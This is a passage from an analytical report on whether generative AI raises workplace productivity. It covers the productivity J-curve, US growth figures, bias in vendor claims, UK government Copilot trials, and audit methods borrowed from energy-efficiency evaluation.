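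They argue that such a technology brings gains only after firms make many other changes. Firms have to train people, reorganize jobs, clean up data and write new procedures, all of which takes staff time away from making things to sell. Accountants treat most of this work as a running cost, and national statisticians follow them. Statisticians count purchased software and research as investment, but not a month that an office spends learning to work differently. So measured output falls, or grows slowly, while the firm is building something of lasting value. Later, the new way of working yields extra output, but the increase seems to have no source because nobody recorded the asset behind it.

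The hypothetical firm from the start of the report sells $1,000,000 of services with 10,000 hours of work. In the first year with AI, its staff spend 500 of those hours learning the tool and rewriting procedures, and sales fall to $950,000. In the second year they spend all their hours serving customers again, and the new procedures help them sell $1,030,000.

| | Year before AI | First year | Second year |
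|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000,000 | $950,000 | $1,030,000 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | $50,000 | 0 |
| Measured output per hour | $100 | $95 | $103 |
| Output per hour with the investment counted | $100 | $100 | $103 |

The official figures would show productivity falling 5% and then rising 8.4%. Actual productivity would be unchanged in the first year and 3% higher in the second. The 3% slightly overstates the efficiency gain from the technology, because part of it is the return on $50,000 of earlier work. If that investment has to earn 20% a year to cover depreciation and financing, the return accounts for $10,000 of the increase, and the remaining gain in efficiency is 2%.

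To apply this to the whole United States, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock prices to estimate how much firms had invested without recording it. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, and the excess grows with its spending on computers, the economists attribute the excess to investments that go with the computers, such as training and procedures. Counting the unrecorded investments that go with computer hardware and software raised their estimate of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

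That method is only as accurate as the share prices it uses. In a boom, it would count investors' optimism as something firms had built, so it is hard to use on AI today. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that the value of seven companies has more than tripled since ChatGPT appeared, while the rest of the American market has risen by about half.

### American factories

The best evidence for an actual dip followed by a rise comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 to study the AI that factories use in production, not chatbots. Plants that adopted it became less productive and less profitable at first. They also held more half-finished goods and bought more robots, as a factory might while rearranging its production line. Plants that had adopted it before 2017 and survived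 grew faster later on.

The growth of surviving factories overstates what a manager could expect when deciding whether to adopt AI, because it leaves out factories that adopted AI, lost money and closed.

The losses fell mainly on older businesses, and about a third of the loss at older plants came from dropping structured management practices. That part of the dip is closer to poor management than to unrecorded investment, because a plant that stops doing something useful hasn't built an asset and may not see a later gain. Chatbots may bring a smaller dip than industrial AI, since a person can start using one without moving any machines.

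### Can the argument excuse any result?

The J-curve is convenient for anyone who sells AI or has bought a lot of it, because they can read weak productivity figures as a sign that investment is under way and strong ones as a sign that it has produced returns. It explains the figures only if some possible result would count against it.

The J-curve can explain only a limited gap, because to hide a gain of a given size, a firm must spend about that much of its output on unrecorded investment. Hiding a 1% gain would take about 24 minutes of each person's 40-hour week, which is plausible. Hiding a 20% gain would take a full day a week from everybody, which managers would notice and surveys would pick up. Recorded spending is small. The median small firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, enough to pay for about seven hours of work at $50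 an hour. Staff time would add to that, but it would have to be enormous to hide a 20% gain. The J-curve can plausibly explain why gains of a few percent are missing from the accounts, but it can't support a claim that AI has already made the typical office 20% more productive.

The kind of new work matters as well as the amount. Among the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described, about 26% involved fitting the tools into the workplace, and about 35% involved checking AI output or keeping its use within the rules. Fitting the tools in is a temporary investment, while checking their output takes up work time for as long as the output needs checking. Humlum and Vestergaard see the widespread new tasks as signs that a firm is at the bottom of the productivity J-curve, an interpretation that fits the integration tasks much better than the checking and compliance tasks.

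The J-curve also makes predictions that separate it from the simpler view that the gains are small and will stay so:

- Firms that adopted earlier should be ahead of firms that adopted later, even when both use the same version of the tool on the same date. If the gains are just small, the date of adoption shouldn't matter much.
- Time spent on training and reorganizing should be high soon after adoption and then fall, with sales per hour rising as it falls.
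- At some point, measured productivity should grow faster than the technology alone can account for.

The comparison has to hold the version of the tool fixed, because models improve every few months and a firm's results could get better every year without any reorganization. Improving results alone would therefore fit either view. The factories that adopted before 2017 pass the first test, subject to the reservation about survivors. In Denmark, people who were already using chatbots in 2023 had done no better than the rest by the end of 2024, but that finding covers only pay, and one extra year is a short head start.

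Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Brynjolfsson's view that the economy is moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Later data can test this claim. His theory also implies that official figures overstate productivity growth during the harvest phase, so anyone who adjusted the weak 2023 figures upward should adjust the stronger figures that follow downward.

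### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether productivity growth has picked up at all. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, estimated before the official figures came out that productivity grew about 1.9% in 2025, just under the long-run average of about 2%. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses a measured growth rate of about 2.5% but concludes that the boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. When demand is strong, firms work their existing staff and machines harder, which raises output per hour for a while without any better technology.

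Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, puts average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.1% a year. He told a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, that would be less than 0.2 points a year. He expects growth to rise from around 1.5% to around 2.5% a year, far short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

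Half a point is about what one would expect from the Danish surveys. The 11 occupations account for a fifth of Danish hours. If everyone in them saved 2.8% of their time and turned all of it into output, national output would rise by about 0.6%. This calculation is crude because it uses another country's workers, relies on their own estimates of time saved, and leaves out every other occupation. Still, it shows how a tool that millions of people use and like could be almost undetectable in the national figures, because output per hour varies by more than this amount from year to year for other reasons.

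Furman also uses the J-curve, in a less sweeping way. He told the same reporter that some firms have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI and haven't yet succeeded, that most firms aren't using it on a large scale, and that perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. The national average gain across these three groups would be small today and could grow as firms move from one group to another. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, interprets the recent data less favorably. By his calculation, growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which has been falling in 2026.

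Federal Reserve staff economists take a position between the two. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, whose analysis mostly dates from June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. They find that its effect on national productivity has been small so far, and they think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

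The figures are also harder to interpret because the United States is building AI while it is learning to use it. Furman's November 2026 estimates cover only the building. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data center boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers was above its old trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output, so the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes people spend more, the boom raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

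If hours worked rose only in line with employment, the boom would have raised output per hour by about 0.3% through demand alone, even if AI had saved no one any time at work. Someone looking for AI's effect in the productivity statistics could easily mistake the effect of data center construction for it. The Economist's article quotes a much larger estimate by Furman, that data centers and related spending accounted for roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The newer figure is much smaller largely because it compares the economy with one that had no boom, and so accounts for imports and for the higher interest rates that held back other spending, such as on housing.

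The model may understate effects. Furman warns in *What If?* that it tends to show small responses to any change, partly because economists fitted it to calm periods. He left the productivity gains from using AI out of the simulation. He believes a small gain is beginning to appear, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large."

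## Which biases to expect from vendors and laboratories

Companies that sell AI publish many of the figures on what it saves at work, and others come from customers who have just bought it and have to justify the expense. These figures can be too high because of *modeling error*, a mistake that a forecaster would make no matter who paid for the forecast. They can also be too high because of *sponsor bias*, a systematic tilt in results that a party with something to gain has produced, paid for or chosen.

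A single wrong number rarely shows whether the cause was honest error or self-interest. The projections in Michigan, for example, were inflated but honest. A series of choices is better evidence. If a vendor chooses a task, a group of customers, a comparison and a list of costs, and each choice is as likely to lower the final figure as to raise it, all four will raise it only one time in sixteen. Still, some honest errors also lean one way, since workers tend to overestimate the time AI saves them whether or not a vendor is asking.

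The two can also combine. An analyst at a software company who finds that the product saves 2% of people's time will probably look for a bug in the calculation, while one who finds 40% may not. Even if every mistake is honest, the ones that go uncorrected tend to overstate the time saved.

### What to look for

| Bias | How it changes the figure | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen tasks | The test covers work that suits the tool | A large percentage for one task, and no word on its share of the working week |
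| Chosen customers | Volunteers or success stories stand in for all users | Far fewer people behind the figure than in the trial |
| Perceived gains presented as measured ones | People overestimate the time they save | Words like "say" or "report", or a share of users where one expects minutes |
| Costs left out | The figure ignores checking, training, failed attempts or fees | No mention of output that people threw away |
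| Weak baseline | The comparison is with a guess, or with an old way of working | No comparison group |
| Commissioned study | The sponsor picks the researcher and the question | The researcher also sells services that depend on the answer |
| Unpublished failures | Poor results stay inside the company | No count of how many pilots the company started |

These biases usually raise the reported gain. A weak baseline can also lower it, for example when people in the comparison group use their own chatbots.

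The choice of task can be enough to determine whether a test shows a gain or a loss. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) includes a small test in which an observer timed staff doing short office tasks with or without Microsoft 365 Copilot. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used the tool. People with Copilot took 70% less time to summarize reports (12 minutes 37 seconds against 41 minutes 34 seconds) and wrote better summaries. However, they took 22% longer to analyze data in Excel and did the work less well. They made presentations 42% faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for people without Copilot.

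Advertisers and critics could each truthfully quote only the result that suits them, the 70% or the Excel result. Only eleven people took part, so neither result is very reliable, and the Department treats the test as a supplement to its other evidence.

### The best of ten pilots

A vendor can also produce a misleading figure by publishing only the best of several honestly run pilots. Suppose ten firms try a tool. Their true gains average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of firms gain between 5% and 15%. The pilots are small, so each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points.

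The measured gains vary more than the true ones, because they include the error. Their standard deviation is √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2 points. The highest of ten values from a bell-shaped distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best pilot will typically show a gain of

10 + 1.54 × 11.2 ≈ 27%

Most of that excess is luck. Real differences between firms account for only 5² / (5² + 10²), or a fifth, of the variation in the measurements. On average, then, only a fifth of the 17-point excess is real, and the true gain at the winning firm is about 13%. If the vendor measured the same firm again, it should expect a result near 13%, and might well attribute the drop to the customer losing interest.

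A new customer should expect even less. Unless it has reason to think it resembles the winning firm, its best guess is the average of 10%, just over a third of the advertised figure.

| Pilots | Measurement error (standard deviation) | Best measured gain | True gain at that firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 27% | 13% |
| 10 | 5 points | 21% | 15% |
| 100 | 10 points | 38% | 16% |

The bias grows as the vendor runs more pilots and shrinks as the pilots are measured more carefully. Reporting all the pilots corrects it, since the average of the ten would usually fall within about 3.5 points of the true gain. Someone who wants to embarrass the vendor could report only the worst of the ten, which would typically show a 7% loss at a firm that had really gained about 7%.

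### Microsoft's advertising claims

The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own body for checking advertisers' evidence, ruled in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) on claims that Microsoft made about Copilot on its website. One claim was that 67% of users "say they are more productive" after 6 weeks with the tool, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after longer.

Microsoft's evidence was a study of 885 people at companies that had bought Copilot. Some had used it for three to six weeks, some for seven to ten, and some for longer. On a five-point scale, they rated how much they agreed with statements about its benefits and the time it saved.

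The Division objected that the percentages, which it didn't dispute, came from a survey of people's perceptions, while an advertisement with exact percentages and time periods reads as an objective finding about productivity. It held that the word "say" did not correct that impression. It also noted that people know Copilot is meant to make them productive, which may influence their answers. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

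Microsoft had argued that people must perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. That is a fair point about adoption, but the 16 developers in METR's first trial perceived a benefit, kept using the tools and took longer to do their work. In its closing statement, Microsoft welcomed the finding that its claims about what Copilot can do, such as summarizing documents, were well supported. It disagreed with the Division's conclusions about its phrasing but promised to follow the recommendations.

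The rise from 67% to 75% may mean that people get more out of Copilot with practice, but it could also appear if some dissatisfied users gave up and nobody's opinion changed. Suppose 100 people start using the tool and 67 find it helpful. If 11 of the other 33 give up, 67 of the remaining 89 find it helpful, which is 75%. Microsoft's survey can't separate learning from dropout because it compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time.

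During the inquiry Microsoft also withdrew five other claims, telling the Division that it had done so in the ordinary course of business. These included claims that Copilot users finished everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote a first draft 43% faster, and that companies could project a return of 112% to 457% over three years. The Division never examined the evidence for the withdrawn claims, so its decision doesn't show that they were false.

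### The British government's Copilot trials

British government departments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on their own staff, and several have published their methods. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the largest trial, in which twelve public bodies gave licenses to 20,000 employees for the last three months of 2024. The headline result was a saving of 26 minutes a day.

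That number comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. They estimated their average daily time saving by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour." Analysts counted the top range as 60 minutes, used the middle of each of the others, and averaged the results. About 17% of respondents had noticed no clear saving. The analysts couldn't establish what people did with the time they saved.

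The respondents were probably more enthusiastic about Copilot than other license holders. Only 2% of them had never used it, while about 20% of license holders did not use it in a typical month. If those 20% saved nothing and everyone else saved 26 minutes, the average would be 21 minutes. If only the respondents saved time, the average would be 9 minutes.

The Digital Service cautioned in its report that readers should weigh self-reported savings alongside other research on how reliable such figures are. But a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) called the methodology "robust," and a comment published by Microsoft presented the result as 26 minutes a day "less time on admin."

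The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own 1,000 licenses, about 70% of which had gone to volunteers. It asked license holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. It received 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from volunteers. Its analysts then made two corrections that a vendor would have little reason to make. They counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person hadn't used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

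The corrections greatly reduced the savings. The average saving fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5 on a brainstorming task and from 2 hours to 0.6 on data analysis. Generating an image went from saving 1.5 hours to adding half an hour. Multiplying the averages by the number of tasks recorded gives a rough total saving for each diary-keeper of about 55 minutes a working day before the corrections, 45 after subtracting unused output, and 25 after also subtracting the extra tasks.

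Subtracting unused output is clearly right. The other correction is too large, because it treats Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick, as worth nothing. If the diary-keepers' estimates are accurate, the best figure is between 25 and 45 minutes.

The Department also said it had found no evidence that time savings led to higher productivity. Its analysts added that productivity "was not a key aim of the evaluation" and that they had collected little data on it, so the evaluation didn't show that Copilot has no effect on productivity.

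The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 users and a comparison group of 2,535 colleagues without a license, adjusted for their jobs, grades and attitudes to AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. Users had volunteered for their licenses or been nominated by colleagues, and nobody had collected data before the trial, so some of the estimated saving may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

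The tax authority, HMRC, dealt with that problem by allocating 3,000 licenses at random. According to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, participants reported saving about an hour a week, after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey.

| Trial | Whose estimates | How it dealt with keen users | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
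| Government Digital Service | 7,115 users | No adjustment | 26 |
| Department for Business and Trade | 300 diary-keepers | Gave about 30% of licenses to randomly chosen staff | 25 to 45, from the diary averages |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | Adjusted for attitudes to AI | 19 |
| HMRC, as reported by Collab365 | Participants | Allocated licenses at random | about 12 |

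The estimates tend to fall as the method improves, as one would expect if keen users inflate the results of simpler surveys. But the departments do different work, and four trials are too few to settle the question. All four, including the HMRC trial, also depend on people's own estimates of their savings.

The lower figures are at least plausible, because the time saving on email that Dillon and colleagues found in software logs comes to about 16 minutes a day, averaged over everyone offered Copilot.

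### The NHS and the 43 minutes

The most widely repeated British figure has the least published evidence behind it. In October 2025 the government announced, in *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, that Copilot "could save" health service staff an average of 43 minutes a day or more. The trial involved more than 30,000 workers at 90 NHS organizations. The press release did not explain how the savings were measured, but Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) reported that the results were based on participants' own estimates.

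The release's figures are also inconsistent. The release projected that a full rollout would save up to 400,000 hours a month. Someone who saves 43 minutes a day saves about 14 hours in a month of 20 working days, so only about 28,000 people would be needed to save 400,000 hours. But the release bases its estimate of the money saved on 100,000 users. Divided among 100,000 people, 400,000 hours is four hours a month each, or 12 minutes a day.

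The monthly total looks more like an estimate than a result of the trial, because someone seems to have multiplied counts of meetings and emails by an assumed saving. The release states that the NHS holds over a million Teams meetings a month and could save 83,333 hours of note-taking, which is exactly five minutes for each of a million meetings. It adds another 271,000 hours that Copilot could save by summarizing emails, or about 1.6 minutes for each of the 10.3 million emails it says the NHS sends in a month.

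Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* cites a story in the magazine Private Eye about a freedom of information request. By this account, the 43-minute figure rests on 86 case studies that the participating organizations submitted themselves, though the evaluation elsewhere gives the number of case studies as 69. It also contains savings of 33 minutes a day and of four hours a month. Office Watch adds that the consulting firm Accenture, which sells Copilot rollouts, wrote the evaluation.

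This account is second-hand, so the 86 case studies remain a reported figure until the document itself is public. The figure of four hours a month has some independent support, because the press release's totals imply it for 100,000 users. Other parts go further than the evidence. Office Watch equates 86 case studies with 86 people, but a case study could describe a whole team. It also calls the HMRC saving carefully measured, although participants reported it themselves. Accenture's interest is a good reason to check the evaluation, but it doesn't prove that anyone distorted it.

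Office Watch prints no reply from NHS England, Microsoft or Accenture to these criticisms, but their earlier public statements support the figure. In the original press release, Darren Hardman, the head of Microsoft in the UK, spoke of "a reported 43 minutes every day." In June 2026 the NHS agreed to extend Copilot to 505,000 staff. NHS England's *500000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* repeated that it "could save" 43 minutes, while Microsoft (2026) wrote that, according to the trial, using Copilot "saved users 43 minutes" a day. In eight months, Microsoft had gone from describing the saving as reported to describing it as achieved, though neither announcement gave new evidence.

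The purchase may still be a good one. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* values the deal at roughly £120 million, or about £240 a person. If an hour of staff time costs £20, each person has to gain 12 hours of useful work to cover that. Even 12 minutes a day would free about 44 hours a year. But this calculation leaves out the cost of training and support, and it assumes that staff put the freed time to use. None of the British trials measured whether they did.

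### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine has the best evidence on how much a sponsor's interest matters, because researchers can compare many company-funded trials with independent ones on similar questions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were about 27% more likely to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions.

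The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most checks of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. A sponsor can still influence the result by choosing a weak comparison treatment or by deciding which studies to publish. The same concern applies to AI research, because a vendor's trial can pass every check on its methods and still have tested only the work that suits the product.

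*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured the effect of unpublished failures. Drug companies had to register their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration, so the study could compare the regulator's records with the journal articles. Of 74 trials, the regulator judged 38 positive, and the companies published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. The companies never published 22 of these, and they published 11 in a form that made them look positive.

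A doctor who read the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the regulator found that 51% had. The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set of trials did.

Those percentages can't be applied to AI. Drug trials have a regulator and an agreed measure of success, which might make the bias smaller than in software marketing, but billions of dollars can depend on a single trial, and few pilots of office software have that much money at stake. The researchers could count the missing trials only because a register existed. Nobody keeps one for pilots of AI tools, so a reader can't tell whether a vendor's ten success stories came from twelve attempts or two hundred.

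### Laboratories that publish unflattering results

Some companies that sell AI also publish unfavorable results. Anthropic cut its projection of productivity growth by half or more after accounting for failed tasks and bottlenecks, and Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research. Several of the researchers who reported that Copilot did not shorten meetings work for Microsoft.

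Figures from a laboratory need careful reading even when they look modest. For example, a laboratory might report that its agents complete 40% of the research tasks its staff give them, up from 20% six months earlier. The laboratory would appear candid because it admits that most tasks fail.

The same numbers can also lead readers to overestimate productivity gains. A doubled success rate doesn't mean that research is going twice as fast, because the rate leaves out the time people spend describing the task, checking the result and dealing with failures.

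The rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If they delegate only what they expect an agent to manage, the rate overstates what agents could do with the rest of the work. If they delegate harder tasks as agents get better, the rate understates the improvement.

Laboratories may have reasons to understate how much AI speeds up their research. A laboratory that announced a large acceleration could expect pressure from regulators and the public to slow down, and might have to meet its own stricter safety requirements. It would also reveal to competitors what works. Google DeepMind published its finding in a safety and security report, where a large acceleration would have been a reason for concern. These incentives aren't evidence that any laboratory understated its results, and the slower stages of research could explain Google DeepMind's finding on their own.

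A laboratory's incentives also vary with its audience. Customers and investors want to hear that AI makes people far more productive, while regulators may be alarmed to hear that it does the same for AI researchers. A reader can check for this bias by comparing what a company tells each audience about the same work over the same months. If the sales material describes a much larger speedup than the safety report, at least one of the two claims needs a better explanation.

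## How to audit a productivity claim after deployment

An employer who doubts a vendor's projection can measure the gain once people are using the tool. Energy regulators have long checked the savings that utilities claim for their efficiency programs in the same way. Employers can copy many of the regulators' methods and avoid some of their mistakes.

### Checking the utilities' claims in California

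Electricity and gas customers in California pay a surcharge that funds rebates, insulation and similar programs. The utilities run the programs and report how much energy the programs save. They also used to manage the studies that checked these reports. In 2005 the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), gave that job to its own staff, who hired outside evaluators.

The programs of 2006 to 2008 cost $2.1 billion, and the evaluators had $97 million to check them. The utilities claimed energy savings equal to 151% of the state's goal, but the evaluators found savings equal to 62% of it, a realization rate of about 41% (62 ÷ 151). Much of the difference came from household light bulbs. The evaluators lowered the estimates of how many bulbs people had installed, how much energy each one saved, and how many buyers had chosen an efficient bulb because of the program.

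If staff already use free chatbots, a paid license adds only the gain beyond what those chatbots give them. Similarly, a rebate on efficient light bulbs saves no extra energy when the buyer would have bought them anyway.

For the 2010 to 2012 programs, evaluators examined 429 projects engineered for individual sites. Lutz and Pagadala's *Discrepancy, What Discrepancy?* analyzes why the savings differed from the claims in the 157 commercial buildings among them. The median project achieved 52% of its claimed electricity savings. Two of the paper's eight reasons stood out. Equipment ran for different hours or at different settings than the claim assumed, and claims used the wrong baseline, for example by comparing a new machine with an old one that the customer was about to replace anyway.

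Some of the errors understated the savings. Correcting the baselines lowered the gas savings but raised the electricity savings, largely because of one big project. In *Measure by Measure*, Lutz and Tirumalashetty found that 35% of an earlier sample of 129 projects had saved more than the utilities claimed. At about 6% of the sites, the main problem was that the equipment didn't work or nobody used it. One manufacturer returned its cooling system to the old settings right after the upgrade to avoid the risk of side effects.

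Most of these problems have a likely equivalent in an AI rollout.

| Reason for the discrepancy | In an energy project | In an AI rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Equipment runs for fewer hours than planned | Staff use the tool on fewer tasks than planned |
| Baseline | The customer would have bought better equipment anyway | Staff already use a free chatbot |
| Calculation method | Software assumes standard opening hours | The vendor applies one time saving to every task |
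| Abandoned equipment | A manager switches the controls back | People stop using their licenses |

Realization rates also varied by type of equipment, from a median of 38% for variable-speed motors to 88% for boilers. So a firm that finds a rate of 40% for a coding assistant shouldn't assume the same rate for a meeting summarizer.

Finding these errors did not ensure that they were fixed. According to the California State Auditor's *The California Public Utilities Commission* (2025), the CPUC reserves 4% of program budgets for evaluation, which came to about $29 million in 2022. Utilities have 60 days to respond to the evaluators' recommendations, but they responded late to eight of the nine studies the auditor checked, in some cases by more than a year. The CPUC kept no record of whether the utilities had carried out the recommendations. One utility spent $33 million over five years on a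 program that installed thermostats and faucet parts and achieved 23% of its projected electricity savings.

### Better forecasts, inspections and bonuses

The audit software in the Illinois weatherization program used no data from energy bills. Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Efficiency Can Deliver for Climate Policy*, trained a machine-learning model on the energy use of more than 13,000 homes in that program, before and after the work. Its predictions for other homes matched their actual energy use on average. The researchers calculated that treating only the 43% of homes where the model predicted benefits would exceed costs would have raised benefits to society from $0.93 to $1.23 per dollar spent. The calculation covers past homes, and no agency had yet chosen homes this way. Still, it suggests that a record of past results can help an organization choose better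 projects as well as lower its expectations.

Since 2013 the federal program has required a certified inspector to check every finished job, and inspectors can send contractors back to fix faults without extra pay. This sets a minimum standard for the quality of the work, but inspectors can't see everything. *Moral Hazard and the Energy Efficiency Gap* (Giraudet, Houde and Maher, 2016) found that work that is hard to inspect saved less energy when crews did it on a Friday. The paper attributes 65% of the gap between predicted and realized savings to this effect.

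In a trial covering about 1,700 weatherization jobs in Illinois, Christensen, Francisco and Myers (2025), in *Incentive-Based Pay and Building Decarbonization*, randomly chose which jobs would pay contractors a bonus for sealing air leaks beyond the target. A fan test measures the leaks as soon as the work is done. The bonuses, which averaged $114 or $283 a job depending on the rate, increased the gas savings from weatherization by 24%. Inspectors also sent contractors back less often to fix air sealing, and the researchers found no sign that contractors neglected the parts of the job that carried no bonus.

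### Paying for measured savings

California also has programs that pay contractors according to savings measured at the customer's meter. In programs that cover many similar customers, at least half of a contractor's pay depends on those savings. Torok, Rudolph and colleagues, who work for the CPUC and the consulting firm DNV, describe in *On their best performance* (2024) how four such programs did between 2019 and 2021.

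The utility's first savings claims for the three home programs were much too high. After its measurement contractor recalculated the savings with a better method, the realization rates were 59%, 43% and 16%. Independent evaluators then got almost exactly the same results as the contractor. Two of the programs cut participants' electricity use by about 7%, compared with less than 1% in similar conventional programs, though differences between the programs make this comparison rough.

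For the business program, the utility recalculated savings at 135% of the original claim, but the evaluators put them at 84%. The difference came mostly from two sites that the utility had left out. The program's 392 sites varied so much in size that a decision about two of them could determine whether it had beaten or missed its claim. Torok and colleagues use this to illustrate why the CPUC now requires a measurement plan before a program starts.

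### Six steps for an AI tool

An employer can adapt these practices as follows.

1. Write down the claim before the rollout. State the outcome, the people, the period and the conditions, for example "claims handlers who use the tool will settle 12% more claims per paid hour, six months after a two-hour training session." Write down who will count in the analysis too, and what result would lead the firm to cancel.
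2. Let chance decide who gets access first. Few firms can train everyone in the same week, so there will be a queue anyway, and drawing lots for places in it costs almost nothing.
3. Measure the furthest output that the firm can observe, such as settled claims instead of drafted letters. Include the time that other people spend checking and redoing the work, and the cost of the tool.
4. Divide the measured gain by the claimed gain, and report the range of realization rates that fit the data as well as the single best estimate.
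5. Find out which assumptions in the claim were wrong, using records of who used the tool, on what, and for how long.
6. Use the result to correct the next projection.

The third step can change the answer a lot. Suppose a support team works 400 hours a week and closes 100 cases. With an AI tool it closes 110, a gain of 10%. But customers used to reopen 5 cases a week and now reopen 9, so the number that stay closed rises from 95 to 101, a gain of 6.3%. If senior colleagues also spend 12 more hours a week checking answers, the gain in cases that stay closed per hour worked is 3.2%. The firm still has to subtract the cost of the subscription from the value of that gain.

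Output at later stages is also harder to measure precisely, because more things affect it. A firm should therefore record earlier measures too, such as drafting time, but calculate the realization rate from the final output.

In the second step, the firm decides whether to assign the tool at random to individuals or to whole teams. If colleagues pass work to one another, a person without the tool may benefit from a teammate who has it, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. Randomizing whole teams avoids most of this problem but requires more people. If teammates' output has a correlation of 0.1, a trial that randomizes teams of ten needs 1.9 times as many people (1 + 9 × 0.1) as one that randomizes individuals to reach the same precision.

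### Randomized encouragement

Many firms will want an audit only after they have given everyone the tool. They can no longer randomize access, but they can randomize help in using it, such as training or an hour with an expert. Fowlie and colleagues used this design in Michigan, where a canvassing campaign offered some households help applying for free weatherization.

Suppose a vendor claims that people who use its tool produce 12% more. A firm has given the tool to 6,400 employees, and 20% of them use it. The firm offers training to a randomly chosen half of the employees. Six months later, 60% of that half use the tool, compared with 20% of the others. Average output, counting users and non-users alike, is 2% higher in the half offered training than in the other half.

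If the training raised output only by getting more people to use the tool, the whole 2% comes from the extra 40 people in every 100 who started. Their average gain is

2% ÷ (60% − 20%) = 5%

and the realization rate is 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%.

The precision of that estimate depends mainly on how many people took part and how much their output varies. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for this audit and for a 700-person audit that finds the same 2%, assuming that output varies between people with a standard deviation of 20% of the average.

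| | 6,400 people | 700 people |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two halves | 1% to 3% | −1% to 5% |
| Gain per person who started because of the training | 2.5% to 7.5% | −2.5% to 12.5% |
| Realization rate | 21% to 63% | −21% to 104% |

The larger audit shows that the tool helps, but less than the vendor claimed. Whether it was worth buying is less certain, because if the license and support cost the equivalent of 3% of a user's output, the firm breaks even at a realization rate of 25%, which is near the bottom of the interval but inside it. In the smaller audit, the vendor could be entirely right or the tool could be slowing people down, so reporting only "a realization rate of 42%" would give a false impression of precision.

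Encouragement audits need many people because dividing by the 40-point difference in tool use between the groups multiplies the error by 2.5, along with the estimate. If everyone in one group used the tool and nobody in the other did, the audit would need about a sixth as many people. In Michigan, the campaign raised participation by only about five percentage points, so the division multiplied the error by 20. Records of past output can reduce the number of people needed. For example, if they explain three-quarters of the variation between people, 1,600 employees would give the same precision as 6,400 without them.

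The method assumes that the training affects output only through the decision to use the tool. That assumption fails if the training also teaches people useful skills unrelated to the tool, or if the 20% who already used it learn to use it better. In both cases, the calculation attributes the extra gain to the new users, so 5% is too high. The method also assumes that the training doesn't discourage anyone from using the tool and that one person's use doesn't change a colleague's output.

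Even when the assumptions hold, the 5% applies only to people who started using the tool because of the training. Enthusiasts who needed no encouragement may gain more, and the 40% who still didn't use the tool might gain less. The design is therefore good for deciding whether to pay for more training, but less useful for estimating how much the tool helps enthusiasts.

### Finding the shortfall and correcting the next projection

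The vendor in this example reached 12% by assuming that people spend 30% of their time on drafting and that the tool cuts that time by 36%. Suppose the firm's records for the new users show that drafting takes 20% of their time, that the tool cuts that time by 30%, and that they use the tool for 80% of drafts. The formula from the insurance office example at the start of the report then gives the gain after each correction.

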